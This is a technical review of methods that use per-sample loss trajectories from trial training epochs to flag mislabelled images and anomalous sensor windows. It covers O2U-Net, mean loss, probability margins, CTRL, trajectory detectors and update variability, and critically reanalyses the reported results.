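Across 42 combinations of dataset, noise, network and training settings, the reported accuracies under Label Wave are within one percentage point of the best epoch's. In two of these, the Label Wave accuracy is higher than the supposed maximum, so the two sets of figures presumably come from different runs. Baygorrea and Gomes wrote their own version, which didn't average the counts, and got similar results, with accuracies 0.1 to 1.1 points below the best epoch's under uniform noise. Averaging the counts over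 three epochs increased the shortfall at 80% noise to 3.0 points.

Hölzl and colleagues use another signal from the training set to decide when to stop training. For each sample, they compare the direction of the weights in the network's last layer with the direction in which that sample alone would move them. The score for an epoch is the average agreement, lowered if a few samples have extreme values. They report that stopping by this score matched or beat most rules that use held-out data, on ImageNet and on a version of CIFAR-10 with human labelling errors. The calculation added about 2.5 seconds to an ImageNet epoch, while evaluating a held-out 1% of the data took 16 seconds.

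All these rules are meant to find the most accurate model, whereas a cleaning run needs the epochs in which the losses best separate good and bad samples. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* proves that, in its two-layer network, the test error is low at the same point where the losses separate the two groups.

In larger networks, accuracy on new data can peak long after the network has started to memorise wrong labels. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks to distinguish 2,800 images of cats from 2,800 of dogs, and added 1,400 images of cars labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. In small or shallow networks, accuracy on new cats and dogs eventually fell as the network memorised the cars. Larger, deeper convolutional networks reached their best accuracy only after fitting every random label. An engineer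 who waited for accuracy to peak would therefore keep training well after the losses had become much less useful for finding mislabelled samples. For such networks, it is safer to set a fixed limit in advance, or to record more epochs than necessary and decide afterwards which ones to average.

### O2U-Net: recording losses over repeated cycles

Huang and colleagues avoid the problem of stopping in time. They let the network overfit and then disturb it repeatedly, so that it passes through the early stage of learning many times. The name O2U-Net refers to this change from overfitting to underfitting. The procedure has four steps:

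1. Pre-training: train on all the data with batches of 128 and a constant learning rate of 0.001, until accuracy on held-out samples is stable.
2. Cyclical training: continue for up to 200 epochs with batches of 16. Lower the learning rate from about 0.01 to 0.001 over 10 or 50 epochs, then raise it again and repeat. Record every loss and subtract the epoch's average.
3. Removal: average each sample's normalised losses and remove the k percent of samples with the highest averages. The value of k comes from an estimate of the noise rate, for example from checking a small random selection by hand.
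4. Retraining: reset the network to new random parameters and train it normally on the remaining data.

In the jth epoch of a c-epoch cycle, the learning rate is 0.01(1 − j/c) + 0.001(j/c). With ten-epoch cycles, it starts at 0.0091, falls by 0.0009 per epoch to 0.001, and then jumps back to 0.0091. The jump moves the parameters away from the values that fitted individual wrong labels. As the rate falls, the network relearns the common patterns first, and the mislabelled samples again have larger losses.

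The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 with ResNet-101. Huang and colleagues flagged as many samples as there were wrong labels, so precision and coverage are equal. The accuracies after retraining are for ten-epoch cycles.

| Noise | Precision, constant rate | Precision, cycled rate | Test accuracy without cleaning | Test accuracy after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 10% | 10.23% | 94.34% | 88.31% | 93.58% |
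| Uniform, 20% | 19.81% | 95.47% | 83.00% | 92.57% |
| Uniform, 40% | 39.96% | 95.67% | 65.66% | 90.33% |
| Uniform, 80% | 80.06% | 89.02% | 15.91% | 37.76% |
| Pairwise, 10% | 9.96% | 91.56% | 88.17% | 94.14% |

At 20% noise, a precision of 95.47% leaves wrong labels on only about 1.1% of the remaining samples. At 80% noise, precision is 89.02%, compared with 80% for random flagging, and about 44% of the remaining labels are still wrong, which helps explain the low accuracy after retraining. Pairwise noise was harder to detect on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with a precision of 64.68%. On Clothing1M, a million shop photographs with about 38% real label errors, the retrained ResNet-101 reached 82.38% accuracy, against 78.52% to 80.46% for three other methods.

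Every value in the constant-rate column is what random flagging would give. This is puzzling because Huang and colleagues also plot losses for CIFAR-100 with 20% noise, and there the most obvious label errors still stand out at a constant rate. Their table gives a precision of 20.56% for the same dataset, network and noise rate, but a ranking with the obvious errors at the top should do better. Part of the plotted gap comes from how they selected the "obvious" errors, since they picked them by their large losses.

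The timing probably explains most of the poor result. The plots start after pre-training, when the network has had time to memorise many wrong labels, and a low constant learning rate does little to undo this. The table's column may come from the same stage or a later one, but the paper doesn't specify which.

Other experiments worked well without cycling the learning rate because they included early training. Yue and Jha only lowered the learning rate, and they sorted 97.4% of CIFAR-10 samples correctly when about 20% were mislabelled. Even if all their mistakes were of one kind, coverage and precision would both be at least about 87%. They used a different kind of noise and clustered whole trajectories, so their results aren't directly comparable with O2U-Net's. Baygorrea and Gomes kept the base learning rate constant, and average losses over the first ten epochs separated the two groups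 almost perfectly at 20% noise. Cycling therefore seems most useful for a network that has already memorised its data, since a trial run from an untrained model already includes the useful early period.

### Storage and computing time

For a million samples and ten epochs, the table contains ten million losses, which take up 40 megabytes at four bytes each. Saving the model's score for every class takes 400 megabytes with ten classes and 40 gigabytes with 1,000. Baygorrea and Gomes limited the storage needed by saving the full scores less often as training went on, but they still recorded the losses at every epoch. Yue and Jha found that using only one epoch in eight reduced the share of correctly sorted samples by at most 2.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. That still left 25 epochs out of 200, so the result doesn't justify skipping epochs in a ten-epoch trial.

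Computing time matters more. Hölzl and colleagues trained a small image model at 1,867 images per second on one graphics processor. At that speed, ten epochs on a million images take about 90 minutes. Recording the losses already computed during training adds very little time. Computing them in a separate pass after each epoch takes roughly a third of the work of training, because the pass doesn't update the model, so ten passes add about 30 minutes. The overhead can be larger in practice. Yue and Jha's first training run took about 1.5 times as long as ordinary training, which would add 45 minutes here. By comparison, a final training run of 90 epochs would take about 13 hours at the same speed, and O2U-Net's 200 cyclical epochs would take about 30 hours, plus pre-training.

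## Ranking samples by mean loss

The simplest way to score a sample is by its mean loss, written m, which is the average of its losses over the trial epochs. With E epochs and a loss of ℓ(t) in epoch t,

m = (ℓ(1) + ℓ(2) + … + ℓ(E)) / E

The correctly labelled sample with the trajectory 2.1, 0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 has a mean loss of 0.74, and the mislabelled one with 2.5, 2.8, 2.6, 1.4, 2.2 has a mean loss of 2.30. A sample is more suspect if its mean loss is larger. Some methods use the area under the loss curve instead. If each epoch has width one, that area is the mean loss times the number of epochs, E, so the ranking is the same.

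### Why average over epochs

A sample's loss at the end of an epoch depends partly on which mini-batches happened to come last. Averaging the loss over epochs reduces this randomness but preserves differences between samples that persist across epochs.

Suppose the losses of mislabelled and correctly labelled samples are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mislabelled samples' mean is 0.5 higher. In a single epoch, a random mislabelled sample has a higher loss than a random correctly labelled one 64% of the time. If all the variation is independent from epoch to epoch, averaging over ten epochs reduces the standard deviation to 0.32 and raises that figure to 87%. But if half of the variance comes from lasting differences between samples, such as some being harder to learn, averaging over ten epochs raises it to only 68%. Averaging doesn't remove these differences,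 so a hard sample can still rank above a mislabelled one.

Gui and colleagues plotted the losses of randomly chosen pairs of samples, one correctly labelled and one mislabelled, with the same given label. The losses fluctuated widely between epochs, but the running mean loss of the correct sample stayed below that of the mislabelled one. These few pairs only illustrate the effect, but a study of labelled videos measured it.

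Alwis, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Knows Best*, trained a network on 50 recordings of gallbladder operations from the Cholec80 dataset, in which each frame is labelled with one of seven surgical phases. They saved the network after each of 200 epochs, ran all 200 versions on 20 other recordings, and averaged each frame's loss across the versions. In ten of these 20 recordings, they had given whole stretches the wrong phase label. In the other ten, they had swapped two neighbouring phases, so every frame kept its correct label but the order was wrong. They also tested the method on EgoPER, a set of head-mounted camera videos of people preparing food.

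| Test videos | AUROC, loss at last epoch | AUROC, mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cholec80, wrong phase labels | 0.818 | 0.920 |
| Cholec80, swapped phases | 0.446 | 0.785 |
| EgoPER, range over five tasks | 0.401 to 0.491 | 0.573 to 0.702 |

Mean loss did better than the last epoch's loss in all seven comparisons, and the last epoch's loss was worse than guessing in six of them. However, the last of 200 epochs is a weak baseline, because the network may have overfitted its training videos by then. The loss from a single earlier epoch might have done better. The results on EgoPER are also modest in absolute terms, although mean loss had the highest AUROC on four of the five tasks when Alwis and colleagues compared it with detectors of unusual events in video.

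Unlike in an ordinary trial run, the network never trains on the frames it scores, so it can't memorise their labels. Checking a whole dataset this way would require cross-validation. The training videos can contain some errors. When Alwis and colleagues corrupted 20% of them, the AUROC on Cholec80 fell only to 0.904 for wrong labels and 0.754 for swapped phases.

The choice of network mattered more, because mean loss can only be used to find errors that break a pattern the model can learn. The results in the table come from a network that processes frames in sequence. A network that processes each frame separately reached 0.984 on the wrong phase labels but 0.481 on the swapped phases, because each swapped frame still matched its label.

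### Ranking within each class

Losses are only comparable between samples with the same given label, so Gui and colleagues rank each class separately. Their algorithm has five steps:

1. Train the network on the noisy data for one epoch, then compute the loss of every sample.
2. Repeat this for every epoch, and average the losses of each sample.
3. Group the samples by given label, and sort each group by mean loss.
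4. From each group, keep a chosen number of samples with the smallest mean losses.
5. Train the classifier on the samples kept.

The algorithm normally keeps slightly fewer samples from each class than the number with correct labels. With the default setting, a class with a noise rate of 40% keeps at most 52% of its samples instead of 60%. The algorithm can keep even fewer if some classes would otherwise take up too much of the cleaned dataset.

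Gui and colleagues tested the ranking itself by keeping the same share of samples with every method and measuring precision, the share of kept samples with correct labels. The table shows some of their results.

| Dataset and noise | Co-teaching | Mean loss, all classes together | Mean loss, class by class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uniform 0.5 | 92.25% | 94.59% | 94.65% |
| CIFAR-10, pairwise 0.4 | 81.36% | 84.60% | 84.68% |
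| CIFAR-10, structured 0.1 | 98.19% | 98.58% | 99.81% |
| CIFAR-10, structured 0.4 | 90.58% | 91.98% | 94.96% |
| CIFAR-100, uniform 0.8 | 33.38% | 65.11% | 66.12% |
| CIFAR-100, pairwise 0.4 | 65.21% | 68.77% | 69.69% |

Mean loss beat Co-teaching in all 21 settings tested. Averaging may not explain the whole difference, because Co-teaching also trains two networks and selects samples separately in each batch. The last two columns are a cleaner comparison. Ranking class by class adds less than 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 with uniform noise of 0.5 or pairwise noise of 0.4, where every class has the same noise rate. With structured noise of 0.4, where some classes have many errors and others none, it reduces the share of wrong labels in the kept data from 8.02% to 5.04%.

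Some of that gain probably depends on knowing the noise rate of each class. With structured noise of 0.4, 20% of all labels are wrong, but 40% of the samples labelled "cat" are really dogs. Keeping the best-ranked 80% of each class would leave in many of those dogs, and even a perfect ranking would give a precision of only 90.5%. The reported 94.96% is higher, so the experiment must have kept different fractions of different classes, or less than 80% of the data overall. An engineer with only a rough overall noise rate would probably see a smaller improvement.

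### How mean loss compares with other scores

Pickler and colleagues compared 25 scoring methods in 17 settings, ten with images and seven with tables of measurements. They had each method flag as many samples as there were wrong labels, so random flagging at a noise rate of 20% would miss 80% of the wrong labels. They assumed an expert would then correct every flagged label, so the share missed is also the share of the original errors left in the dataset.

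Four of the scores show what mean loss does well and badly:

- **Last-epoch loss** uses only the final epoch.
- **Mean loss** averages the losses over all epochs.
- **Mean probability** averages the probability of the given label over all epochs, and then takes minus the logarithm of that average.
- **Mean-probability margin** averages the probabilities of all classes over all epochs. It then takes the logarithm of the highest average among the other classes, divided by the average for the given label.

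The table gives the percentage of wrong labels missed in the image experiments. CIFAR-10N consists of the CIFAR-10 images with labels from human annotators, and has two versions, one labelled more carefully than the other. Food-101N contains photographs of food in 101 classes.

| Dataset and noise | Last-epoch loss | Mean loss | Mean probability | Mean-probability margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uniform 20% | 9.0 | 7.5 | 7.6 | 7.2 |
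| CIFAR-10, uniform 50% | 8.5 | 6.0 | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-10, pairwise 20% | 13.3 | 15.6 | 8.1 | 6.1 |
| CIFAR-100, uniform 20% | 12.6 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 9.5 |
| CIFAR-100, uniform 50% | 9.6 | 8.6 | 8.5 | 8.8 |
| CIFAR-100, pairwise 20% | 49.3 | 47.1 | 41.4 | 17.7 |
| CIFAR-10N, human errors 9% | 33.9 | 26.3 | 25.2 | 23.4 |
| CIFAR-10N, human errors 40% | 15.8 | 17.2 | 15.4 | 12.6 |
| Clothing1M, real errors 38% | 32.3 | 32.1 | 31.6 | 28.4 |
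| Food-101N, real errors 19% | 43.8 | 36.2 | 33.1 | 35.1 |

Ranking by mean loss missed fewer wrong labels than ranking by last-epoch loss in 15 of the 17 settings, including all seven with tabular data. The largest improvement was on a dataset of human movements, where the share of wrong labels missed fell from 33.9% to 5.5%. The two exceptions were CIFAR-10 with pairwise noise and the noisier version of CIFAR-10N, which are in the table.

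The margin in the last column missed fewer wrong labels than mean loss in 12 of the 17 settings. In Pickler and colleagues' results, it missed the fewest of any method in only four settings and tied for the fewest in a fifth, although they describe it as the best method in most scenarios. It is better described as the safest choice for images, since it was within two percentage points of the best method in all ten image settings. It was less dependable on tabular data. On a small set of fetal heart recordings, it missed 30.6% of the wrong labels, while the best method missed 20.9%.

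These results help to separate two weaknesses of mean loss. One is its sensitivity to extreme values. Suppose a correctly labelled sample has a given-label probability of 0.9 in four epochs and 0.001 in a fifth, perhaps because of a bad crop. Its mean loss is 1.47, so it looks more suspect than a mislabelled sample with a steady probability of 0.25, whose mean loss is 1.39. Averaging the probabilities before taking the negative log ranks the two correctly, because the correct sample then scores 0.33 and the mislabelled one still scores 1.39. On CIFAR-10 with pairwise noise, this change alone cut the share of wrong labels missed from 15.6% to 8.1%. It requires no extra records, because the given label's probability can be computed from the loss as e^(−loss).

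The other weakness is that the loss doesn't show which class, if any, the model prefers to the given label. If a truck is labelled "automobile" and the model gives truck 0.6 and automobile 0.4, the loss is 0.92. An ambiguous but correctly labelled photograph might get 0.3 for its own class and 0.1 for each of seven others, which gives a larger loss of 1.20. The margin correctly ranks the truck higher, at ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, compared with ln(0.1/0.3) = −1.10 for the ambiguous photograph, whose given label is still the most probable one.

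This matters most when wrong labels are concentrated in one other class, as in pairwise noise. On CIFAR-100, averaging probabilities instead of losses reduced the share of wrong labels missed only from 47.1% to 41.4%, while using the margin reduced it to 17.7%. Ranking each class separately is unlikely to solve this. In Gui and colleagues' experiment with the same dataset and noise, the precision of the kept data implies that mean loss missed about 41% of the wrong labels when all classes were ranked together and 39% when each was ranked separately.

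The choice of epochs also explains part of the poor performance. Pickler and colleagues trained for twice as long and used a small set of samples with known label errors to choose which epochs to average. When this set was 5% of the training data, mean loss missed 7.5% of the wrong labels on CIFAR-10 with pairwise noise, compared with 15.9% before. On the noisier CIFAR-10N, the share fell from 17.1% to 12.8%. It was still 40.9% on CIFAR-100 with pairwise noise, so choosing better epochs doesn't make up for the lack of information about the other classes.

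None of the scores can be expected to work where most labels in a class are wrong. One class in the part of Clothing1M they used has 149 correct labels and 1,185 wrong ones, and most of the methods did no better than random flagging on that class.

Mean loss therefore works almost as well as the margin for uniform noise, but the margin is probably worth the extra storage for human labelling errors, which often involve two similar classes. The program can keep a running total of each class's probability for each sample, so the storage doesn't grow with the number of epochs. For a million samples, the totals take 40 megabytes with ten classes and 4 gigabytes with 1,000.

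Counting the epochs in which the model's predicted class differs from the given label takes fewer resources. This count missed 5.6% of the wrong labels on CIFAR-10 with pairwise noise and 17.7% on CIFAR-100, about the same as the margin. It did worse than mean loss on CIFAR-100 with uniform noise, missing 12.5% at a noise rate of 20%. *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* instead averages a margin computed in each epoch, which it describes as less likely to confuse hard samples with mislabelled ones.

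### Clustering whole trajectories

Mean loss gives every epoch the same weight, although some epochs separate the two groups better than others. Clustering methods can adjust the weights automatically. The usual algorithm, k-means, places a chosen number of centres among the loss trajectories and assigns each trajectory to the nearest centre.

With two clusters, this is equivalent to a weighted version of mean loss. Let a(t) and b(t) be the losses of the two centres in epoch t. A trajectory is closer to centre b if the sum of (b(t) − a(t))·ℓ(t) over all epochs is above a fixed value. Each epoch's weight is the gap between the centres in that epoch. If the centres were the two example trajectories at the start of this section, the weights would be 0.4, 1.9, 2.2, 1.2 and 2.1, so the first epoch, when the network has learned little, would have little effect.

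CTRL, the method of Yue and Jha, applies this idea to each class separately:

1. Divide the training run into one, two or four windows of equal length.
2. In each window, group the trajectories of a class into two or three clusters.
3. Mark the samples in the one or two clusters with the largest losses as suspect.
4. Treat a sample as correct if enough windows have left it unmarked.

CTRL tries several combinations of these settings and chooses one mainly by how distinct the resulting groups are. Unlike O2U-Net, it doesn't need an estimate of the noise rate. On CIFAR-10 with 10% noise, it sorted 98.6% of samples correctly, compared with 93.2% for Confident Learning, a widely used method based on cross-validated predictions. Treating every label as correct would score 90.1%. With no added noise, CTRL flagged 2.1% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and 3.3% in CIFAR-100, though some of these may really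 be wrong.

Pickler and colleagues compared CTRL with a plain ranking by mean loss, which Yue and Jha had not done, and found CTRL's performance inconsistent. A version of CTRL that clusters disagreements between predictions and labels had the lowest error of any method on CIFAR-10 with pairwise noise, missing 5.3% of the wrong labels. On the cleaner version of CIFAR-10N, however, the version that clusters losses missed 44.5%, compared with 26.3% for mean loss. Choosing its settings using known label errors reduced this to 26.2%, which suggests that CTRL's automatic choice of settings is a weak point. Pickler and colleagues also blame the voting, which produces many ties when they need a full ranking.

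Zhang and colleagues clustered their retina photographs by six summary numbers instead of full trajectories:

- the mean loss over all eight epochs
- the mean loss over the first four
- the epoch just before the largest drop in loss
- the mean loss up to and including that epoch
- the mean loss after it
- the difference between the last two means

Four of the six numbers are mean losses over some part of the run. The paper doesn't test mean loss alone, so it provides no evidence that the other numbers help. It also doesn't mention rescaling the numbers before clustering, and without that, the position of the largest drop, which ranges from 1 to 7, could easily outweigh differences in loss.

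The flagged list was still useful for review. Correcting the wrong labels among the 980 flagged images (9.1% of the dataset) reduced the share of wrong labels from 6% to 1.5%. A retrained network's best test accuracy rose from 95.93% to 96.50%, close to the 96.57% it reached with entirely correct labels. The improvement amounts to eight of the 1,400 test images, so it could be partly chance.

### Training a detector on trajectories

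Instead of choosing a formula, an engineer can train a second network to recognise the trajectories of mislabelled samples. Jia, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from Training Dynamics*, did this in three steps:

1. Take a fairly clean dataset, change some labels deliberately, and keep a record of which ones.
2. Train a classifier on it, and record the probability of the given label for every sample at every epoch.
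3. Train a detector to predict from each sequence of probabilities whether the label was one of those changed.

The detector is a small LSTM, a type of network that processes a sequence one value at a time. Its input contains the same information as a loss trajectory. After training on CIFAR-100 with added errors, it can score trajectories from other datasets without further training.

Jia and colleagues tested the detector by removing the samples it flagged and retraining the classifier. On a 50-class part of WebVision, accuracy rose from 78.6% without cleaning to 81.4%, compared with 80.2% when they chose the samples by average margin. On 100,000 images from Clothing1M, it rose from 64.2% to 68.2%, compared with 66.5% for the average margin. With artificial uniform noise the two methods were closer, and the average margin did better in two of eight settings. These experiments don't include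 mean loss, so they don't show how much the detector improves on it.

The detector still worked well on a different dataset when up to 20% of the supposedly clean labels it learned from had been wrong from the start. But a detector trained on runs of one length may not suit runs of another, so an engineer with a ten-epoch trial would probably need to train one on ten-epoch trajectories.

Jia and colleagues also estimated which epochs influenced the detector's output for three mislabelled samples. The first half of training, before the learning rate dropped, had the most influence. The second half also contributed, and the probabilities of mislabelled samples varied more in that half than those of correctly labelled ones. Mean loss doesn't measure this variation, since a steady trajectory and an erratic one can have the same average.

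## Ranking samples by how much their loss updates vary

Update variability, written v, measures how unevenly a sample's loss changes from epoch to epoch. Li and colleagues introduced it to find abnormal samples whose losses swing up and down without being especially large on average. With E trial epochs and a loss of ℓ(t) after epoch t,

Δ(t) = ℓ(t) − ℓ(t−1)

v = standard deviation of Δ(1), Δ(2), …, Δ(E)

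The standard deviation measures the spread around the average update, so a steady fall in loss adds nothing to the score. A sample whose loss falls by exactly 0.2 in every epoch has a v of zero. The formula also uses ℓ(0), the loss before training, so the engineer has to run the untrained model over the whole dataset once.

### Three worked trajectories

The table shows three invented samples from a ten-class problem, each with a starting loss of 2.3.

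| Sample | Losses, epochs 1 to 5 | Updates | m | v | v without the first update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, correct | 0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | −1.4, −0.5, −0.2, −0.1, 0 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| Steadily mislabelled | 2.6, 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.0 | +0.3, +0.2, +0.1, +0.1, 0 | 2.86 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Oscillating | 1.0, 2.6, 0.8, 2.4, 0.7 | −1.3, +1.6, −1.8, +1.6, −1.7 | 1.50 | 1.58 | 1.68 |

The easy sample's loss updates average −0.44. Their squared differences from that average have a mean of 0.258, so their standard deviation is √0.258 ≈ 0.51.

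The oscillating sample has by far the largest v, although its mean loss is about half that of the steadily mislabelled sample. But v fails to single out the steadily mislabelled sample, ranking it below the sample that the model learned fastest. Fast learning produces one large drop in loss followed by small ones, and this variation raises v. Leaving out the first update cuts the fastest-learned sample's v from 0.51 to 0.19, but the steadily mislabelled sample still scores lower.

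Subtracting each epoch's average loss, as Huang and colleagues did before averaging, would probably help more. If most of the training set behaved like the easy sample, the easy sample's adjusted updates would all be zero. The mislabelled sample's would be +1.7, +0.7, +0.3, +0.2 and 0, giving a v of 0.60. Li and colleagues use the raw losses.

Random noise in the recorded losses affects v more than m. Suppose each recorded loss includes independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, perhaps from random cropping. Over ten epochs, this adds noise of about 0.03 to m, but it raises v to about 0.14 even for a sample whose underlying loss is constant. Measuring the losses in a separate pass without augmentation is therefore more important for v than for m.

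### Why a bad sample's loss might oscillate

Li and colleagues interpret strong oscillation in a sample's loss as a sign that its gradient points in a different direction from those of normal samples. A training step changes a sample's loss by roughly −η g·G, where η is the learning rate, g is the sample's gradient, and G is the average gradient of the mini-batch. For a normal sample, most of G comes from similar samples, so g·G is usually positive and the loss falls.

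Training on other samples does little to lower an abnormal sample's loss. The loss drops when the model trains on the sample's own batch and may rise again as the model trains on other batches. The loss at the end of an epoch therefore depends partly on how late in the epoch the shuffle placed the sample. The order matters less for a normal sample, because similar samples appear throughout the epoch.

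This plausible explanation doesn't imply that every bad sample's loss oscillates. If g·G stays negative, the loss keeps rising, as it does at first for a car labelled "truck" among many correctly labelled cars. v is large only if the size or sign of the effect changes between epochs. Oscillation also isn't unique to bad samples. The losses of hard samples often fluctuate in classification, according to *DiscrimLoss* (2022).

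A large v can also partly reflect a large loss, because doubling all of a sample's losses doubles its v. For example, when the loss is a reconstruction error, an abnormal window of sensor readings might have an error of about 9 that varies by a tenth between epochs. Its updates would be far larger than those of a normal window whose error stays below 0.02.

### The original experiment

Li and colleagues tested m and v separately and together on four datasets:

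- **SWaT** contains 11 days of readings from a small working water treatment plant, taken every second.
- **WADI** contains 16 days of readings from a similar model of a city's water distribution network. They left out the last day because the network was operating differently.
- **PUMP** contains five months of readings from a small town's water pumps, taken every minute.
- **PSM** contains 21 weeks of measurements from eBay's servers, also taken every minute.

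Each dataset has a training set that is supposed to be free of anomalies and a test set that contains labelled ones. Li and colleagues took short windows of anomalous readings from the test set and inserted them at random into the training set. They used 11 contamination levels from 0% to 20%.

They trained four kinds of detector: an LSTM autoencoder, which reconstructs a window of readings; an LSTM that predicts the next readings; DAGMM; and DeepSVDD. DAGMM and DeepSVDD were not designed for time series but often serve as baselines. The two LSTM models used windows of 5 to 20 readings.

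At every contamination level, they ran ten trial epochs and set τ, the fraction of the data each score may discard, to 0.2. Before the final training run, the combined filter therefore discarded every sample among the 20% with the largest m or the 20% with the largest v.

For comparison, they also trained without a filter, with m alone and with v alone, and repeated every combination five times, for a total of 3,520 results. They measured detection by AUROC and by the best F1 score across all alarm thresholds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the precision and coverage of a detector's alarms.

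Without filtering, both LSTM models performed much worse as contamination increased. All three filters reduced this decline. Filtering by v alone gave better detectors than filtering by m alone on SWaT and PUMP, but worse ones on PSM. With no contamination, the combined filter discarded more than 20% of the data, yet the resulting detectors were about as good as those trained on all of it. Li and colleagues had expected that discarding some normal data would do little harm, because the patterns in normal time series repeat.

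The table gives the percentage coverage of the injected anomalies for the LSTM autoencoder. The last column gives the possible range for the share of all data that the combined filter discarded, calculated from the coverage figures.

| Dataset | 6% contamination: m / v / both | 20% contamination: m / v / both | Data discarded by both, at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 96.33 / 89.12 / 97.90 | 43.38 / 84.65 / 94.16 | 30–33% |
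| WADI | 41.57 / 78.86 / 82.11 | 20.88 / 86.59 / 87.80 | 33–36% |
| PUMP | 100.00 / 99.84 / 100.00 | 71.13 / 99.68 / 100.00 | 26% |
| PSM | 90.41 / 68.84 / 96.25 | 69.22 / 68.99 / 83.95 | 23–29% |

At 6% contamination, m found more of the anomalies than v on SWaT and PSM, and the two were almost equal on PUMP. At 20%, v found far more than m on SWaT, WADI and PUMP, and the two were equal on PSM. With the prediction model, the results at 20% were similar, but v already found more than m on SWaT at 6% (92.06% against 82.80%).

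### Comparison with chance

Discarding a random 20% of the samples would remove about 20% of the anomalies. On WADI at 20% contamination, m covered 20.88% of them with the autoencoder and 20.44% with the prediction model, which is no better than chance. At 6% contamination, m did about twice as well as chance. v covered at least 67% of the anomalies in every reported case, for both models.

The combined filter discards every sample that either score flags, so it always catches at least as many anomalies as either score alone. Whether the extra score is useful depends on how much more data it removes.

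On WADI at 20% contamination, m flagged a fifth of the dataset. The anomalies it flagged made up 4.2% of the dataset, so the other 15.8% were normal samples. Together, m and v flagged anomalies amounting to 17.6% of the dataset. Counting the normal samples flagged by m as well, the combined filter discarded at least 33.4% of the data. Adding m to v therefore removed at least another 13.4% of the dataset but raised coverage by only 1.2 percentage points. Removing that many of the remaining samples at random would have raised it by about 2.2 points.

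By the same calculation, the combination also does better than random removal on the other datasets where v left many anomalies behind. On SWaT, adding m raised coverage by 9.5 points, compared with about 2 for random removal. On PSM, it raised coverage by 15 points, compared with at most 3.5. The two scores therefore seem to find different anomalies on these datasets. A fairer test would let v alone discard as much data as the combined filter, but Li and colleagues did not run that test.

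### How realistic the injected anomalies were

The way Li and colleagues contaminated the training data may explain part of these results. In SWaT, one event of nearly ten hours accounts for around 65% of all anomalous readings, according to *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024). This event is also easy to spot from a single sensor. Most of the windows injected into SWaT therefore probably came from it and looked much alike.

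The anomalous samples may also have overlapped or repeated. *CANDI* (2026) lists 495,000 training readings and 449,919 test readings for SWaT, with 12.1% of the test readings (about 54,000) anomalous. Making a fifth of the training data anomalous takes about 99,000 anomalous readings if they replace normal ones, or 124,000 if they are added. Unless Li and colleagues used only part of the training data, each anomalous reading would have to appear about twice on average.

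A model can learn a pattern that appears this often almost as easily as a normal one, so its losses on that pattern fall early. This would explain why m's coverage on SWaT dropped from 96% to 43% as contamination rose. Real contamination could behave the same way if one fault keeps recurring, but unrelated faults would be harder to learn.

It might also explain why v still worked, for a reason unrelated to oscillation. Windows with extreme readings can have a very large loss before training. If the model learns them in the first epoch, the first update is a large drop and the others are small. Over ten epochs, a single drop of size d followed by no change gives a v of 0.3d, while m stays small. Li and colleagues show no individual loss trajectories and did not test v without the first update, so it isn't clear how much of v's coverage came from oscillation.

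The injected windows also came from a later period than the rest of the training data. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) compared the two periods of SWaT and found that many sensors had clearly different distributions of readings. The filter may therefore have flagged some windows because conditions at the plant had changed. One could check this by injecting normal windows from the test period and counting how many the filter flags, but Li and colleagues report no such control.

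Li and colleagues may also overstate the damage from contamination. They trained the unfiltered models on anomalies taken from the test set and don't mention removing those windows before testing. If the windows stayed in the test set, a model that had memorised them would fail to detect them, and a filter that removed them from training would look especially useful. Contamination does cause harm in other settings, however. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) used two datasets whose training data already contained labelled anomalies, and detection was worse when those anomalies stayed in.

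The datasets have further problems. *Position* (2024) argues that researchers should stop using SWaT as a benchmark because it is flawed and unreliable. *CLEANet* (Zhang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) reports sudden jumps and subtler irregularities in the PSM training set that resemble the labelled anomalies in the test set. Coverage counts only the injected anomalies, so it does not increase when a filter finds these irregularities.

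### Models on which the filter failed

The filter did not help with DAGMM or DeepSVDD, and the reasons show what kind of model the trial run needs.

DAGMM compresses each sample and assumes that the compressed samples form a few bell-shaped clusters, which is a strong assumption that limits what the model can fit. Li and colleagues found DAGMM less sensitive to contamination than the LSTM models and concluded that it underfits. Underfitting leaves large losses on normal samples, which make both scores unreliable. Contamination also harmed DAGMM less, so there was less for a filter to correct.

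DeepSVDD has a different problem. It turns each sample into a point and trains the network to move all the points towards one centre. The loss is the squared distance from that centre:

loss(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖²

Here φ(x) is the network's output for sample x, and c is the centre. Every sample has the same target, so learning to place normal samples near c tends to move abnormal ones there too. Li and colleagues found that all the losses approached zero smoothly. Neither m nor v can then separate the two groups. An autoencoder, by contrast, has to reproduce each sample's own readings, so it must learn something for an unusual sample that it does not need for the others.

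The filter produces a list of samples, so an engineer could run the trial epochs with an autoencoder and then train DeepSVDD on the samples that remain. Li and colleagues used the same type of model for both steps, so they did not test how well this would work.

### Later tests by other groups

The closest independent test gave much smaller improvements. In *Angel or Devil*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) implemented the filter as a baseline for their own method and applied it to four newer detectors on ten datasets, including SWaT and PUMP. They added no anomalies, so the only ones the filter could remove were those already in the training sets. The table shows F1 scores averaged over five runs. The last two columns give the average change in percentage points, calculated from the scores for each dataset.

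| Detector | F1, no filter | F1, filtered | Change, all ten datasets | Change, without PUMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TcnED | 84.0 | 86.0 | +1.9 | +0.7 |
| TranAD | 73.0 | 74.1 | +1.1 | −0.4 |
| NeuTraL | 72.9 | 72.4 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| NCAD | 75.6 | 77.2 | +1.6 | +1.8 |

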